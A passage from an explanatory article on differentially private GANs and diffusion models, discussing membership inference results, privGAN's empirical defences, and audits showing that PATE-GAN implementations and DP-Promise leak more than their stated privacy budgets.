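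| None | 1 | 0.74 | 5.1 | – | – | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.53 | 39.7 | 0.51 | 18.6 | 0.60 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.50 | 101.8 | 0.49 | 34.1 | 0.55 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.49 | 183.2 | 0.48 | 73.2 | 0.52 | 72.9 |

When the models are trained without differential privacy, the attack works about equally well on the GANs and the diffusion model. At ε = 10 it nearly fails on the GANs but still works somewhat on the diffusion model, where it flags 56% of members and wrongly flags 40% of non-members. At ε = 1 its AUC of 0.52 on the diffusion model could be due to chance, since its AUCs of 0.48 and 0.49 on the GANs are about as far below 0.5. But its accuracy on the diffusion model is 55%, so a little leakage may remain.

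For a data holder worried only about this attack, reducing the adaptive GAN's ε from 10 to 1 would quadruple its FID and add no protection. But the attack is a weak test of the guarantee. Against a GAN with no protection, it scored 0.74, about what the formula allows at ε = 1. That score is also an average over ordinary digits, while the guarantee covers even the most unusual image in the dataset, which is probably the easiest to detect.

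### Are GANs inherently safer?

Sebag and colleagues conclude that GANs have a structural advantage over diffusion models. The best evidence is the adaptive GAN at ε = 10, where the attack AUC is 0.51, compared with 0.60 for the diffusion model. The two models' images are fairly similar in quality, so poor images can't explain most of the difference.

Their theoretical argument is much weaker. It concerns stability, meaning how much a network's loss can change when one image is removed from the training set. For m training images, clipping norm C and step sizes α_t, they derive these upper bounds for GANs and diffusion models:

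$$\beta_{\text{GAN}} \le \frac{2LC}{m}\sum_t \alpha_t, \qquad \beta_{\text{diff}} \le \frac{4\bar{\lambda}LBC}{m}\sum_t \alpha_t$$

Here L describes how quickly a network's output changes with its parameters, B is the largest error that the diffusion model makes, and λ̄ is the average weight in its loss. This weight is large because errors on lightly noised images count heavily. Sebag and colleagues also assume that diffusion models train for more steps. They conclude that the diffusion model has a far less stable loss and leaks more.

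A higher upper bound does not imply more leakage, because the true value may lie far below it. The factor λ̄ can also be avoided, because the attack uses the unweighted denoising error, and bounding that error directly gives a limit without λ̄. Diffusion models do not always take more training steps, either. In their benchmark, Gong and colleagues train DPGAN's discriminator and DPDM for the same number of steps on every dataset.

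The derivation has a gap because it assumes that training runs with and without one image make the same update whenever that image is absent from the batch. After the first batch that contains the image, the two networks have different parameters, so they compute different gradients even for identical batches.

The bounds also leave out the privacy noise. In Sebag and colleagues' experiment, the two kinds of model differ only after they add the noise, so the bounds can't explain the difference.

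The experiment's attack on GANs needs the discriminator, which data holders normally discard, whereas its attack on diffusion models uses the network that they release. The GAN result therefore provides little evidence about what an attacker could learn from the generator. The attack on diffusion models also uses a stronger statistical test, which compares how likely each score is for members and for non-members, and this could produce part of the gap. The results make it plausible that a diffusion model leaks more than a GAN at the same ε, but they all come from MNIST and don't establish a general rule.

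### Protection without a proof

If known attacks fail even at ε = 10, a data holder might reasonably ask for protection against those attacks instead of a formal guarantee. Mukherjee and colleagues designed privGAN for this purpose. They divide the training images among several generator-discriminator pairs and add another network, trained to identify which generator made an image. Each generator is trained to fool both this network and its own discriminator. A generator that memorised its own share of the images would be easy to identify, so training against this network discourages memorisation. A parameter λ sets the network's weight in the generators' training.

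The table gives the accuracy of two attacks on an ordinary GAN and on privGAN. The first uses the discriminators' scores to pick out training images, and the second uses generated images to identify which of two sets was used for training.

| Dataset | Attack uses | Guessing | Ordinary GAN | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Discriminators | 10% | 46.7% | 14.4% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
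| MNIST | Generated images | 50% | 79% | 71% | 68% | 56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Discriminators | 10% | 52.7% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 9.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Generated images | 50% | 75% | 73% | 70% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | Discriminators | 10% | 72.3% | 56.8% | 42.4% | 15.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated images | 50% | 62% | 61% | 56% | 52% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, setting privGAN's λ to 0.1 or 1 had almost no effect on downstream accuracy. These settings largely defeated the discriminator attack but reduced the success of the attack on generated images by only 2 to 11 points. The attack on generated images matters more in practice because data holders can withhold the discriminators.

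Mukherjee and colleagues also compared privGAN with DPGAN and found that privGAN's images were more useful at a similar level of resistance to the discriminator attack. They acknowledge that DPGAN's guarantee is stricter than this attack requires. The comparison dates from 2020, before Bie and colleagues showed how much DPGAN improves with more discriminator steps. Still, one result supports the case for weaker protection, because DPGANs with ε of 25 and 100 resisted the attack about as well as privGAN with λ = 10, even though budgets that large provide no meaningful formal guarantee.

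Another argument is that ordinary GANs already provide some privacy. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2021) proved in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-Generated Samples* that, under certain assumptions, n images from a GAN trained on m images satisfy differential privacy with δ proportional to n/m. This is a weak guarantee, since δ should stay below 1/m. Ignoring constant factors, δ is already 1/m for a single generated image and about 1 for a synthetic dataset as large as the original, at which point the guarantee provides no protection.

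Measured protection applies only to the attacks somebody has tried, which is the main objection to relying on it. In the privGAN experiments on 13,233 face photographs, for example, the discriminator attack was 10.7% accurate at λ = 1 and 8.6% at λ = 10, slightly worse than guessing, so the larger λ appears safer. But Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the overall difference between the scores of training images and other images, which determines the best accuracy that any attack based on one discriminator's scores could reach. If an image is equally likely to come from either group, that best accuracy rose from about 55% at λ = 1 to 63% at λ = 10. Some of the rise may be chance, but an attack that uses only high scores can miss a difference that a better attack would find.

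Hayes and colleagues tested several defences without formal guarantees in 2017 and found that they failed, made training less stable or made the images worse. Later attacks can't overturn a guarantee with a valid proof. Mukherjee and colleagues accept that privGAN offers no comparable guarantee and suggest that data holders test each model with the best attacks available before releasing it.

### When the stated guarantee is false

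The guarantee protects the training images only if its proof is correct and the program follows it. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) checked six public versions of PATE-GAN, a method in which discriminators vote on generated records. All six, including three from members of the group that invented the method, leaked more than their stated ε of 1 allows.

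Their audit turns the limit on attackers around. If an attacker succeeds more often than a given ε allows, the true ε must be higher. Let $\bar{\alpha}$ and $\bar{\beta}$ be cautious upper estimates, at 95% confidence, of how often the attack wrongly reports a member and how often it misses one. The true ε is then at least

$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}-\delta}{\bar{\beta}},\; \ln\frac{1-\bar{\beta}-\delta}{\bar{\alpha}},\; 0\right\}$$

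Ganev and colleagues trained each version 1,000 times with a chosen target record and 1,000 times without it, then used a classifier to predict from the synthetic data alone whether the target had been included. The first dataset they tested was an artificial worst case with four identical records, (0, 0, 0), and a target of (1, 1, 1). The second was a real table of 858 patients screened for cervical cancer, with an unusual patient as the target. In both tests, the measured ε was far above 1 for all six programs.

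The audit could not have measured an ε above about 4.7 because its final test used only 400 models trained with the record and 400 trained without it. Even an attack that makes no mistakes in 400 attempts might have a true error rate of 0.9%. Confirming a leak of ε = 10 this way would take about 81,000 models of each kind. An audit of this design can therefore expose a false claim of ε = 1 but has little chance of exposing a false claim of ε = 10.

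To find out why the programs leaked, Ganev and colleagues read the code and found 19 privacy violations. Among them:

- Two versions have no voting discriminators at all. A single discriminator trains on all the records, and the program does not keep track of the privacy loss.
- In another, every voting discriminator ends up with access to all the data instead of its own share, and an indexing error makes the reported ε much too low.
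- One version adds too little noise because it multiplies by a parameter where it should divide.
- Four versions read the smallest and largest value of each column directly from the private data.

The two versions that follow the published method most closely failed the audit, even though they overestimate ε, which should make them stop training early and leak less. Ganev and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the published privacy analysis, which leaves out a condition of the theorem it relies on.

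One violation also affected the reported quality, because the first public version copies the exact proportion of each class from the private data into the synthetic data. Its classification scores nearly matched the original paper's with this leak, but once the leak was removed, the advantage over guessing was about 25% smaller than the paper reported. Ganev and colleagues told the developers about the errors in June 2024. None had been fixed by February 2025, although two of the programs belong to software libraries that are each downloaded more than 4,500 times a month.

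In DP-Promise, a diffusion model that Gong and colleagues excluded from their benchmark, they found the error in the proof itself. Diffusion training turns an image x₀ into a noisy version

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,e$$

where e is random noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a known number. DP-Promise counts this noise as privacy protection and adds none to the gradients when it is strong enough. But the training loss also uses e itself, as the answer that the network has to predict. Anyone with both x_t and e can subtract the noise and recover the image exactly:

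$$x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,e}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Noise protects an image only if the rest of the computation has no access to the noise. Gong and colleagues show that the proof fails, but they did not attack a trained model, so the size of the leak is unknown.

A less visible error is in how programs choose batches. The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes that each image enters each batch independently at random. Many programs instead shuffle the dataset and work through it in order, which is faster and easier to implement. With 60,000 images and batches of 128, random sampling leaves a given image out of a whole pass about 37% of the time. Shuffling uses every image exactly once per pass, so an attacker has less uncertainty than the accounting assumes.

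Annamalai and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or Not to Shuffle*, audited models trained on shuffled batches and found leakage up to four times the stated ε. If a GAN's ε were understated by the same factor, a stated value of 1 could mean a true value of 4, which would raise the limit on an attacker's accuracy from 73.1% to 98.2%. Bie and colleagues' DPGAN avoids this problem by drawing its batches at random, as the privacy accounting requires.
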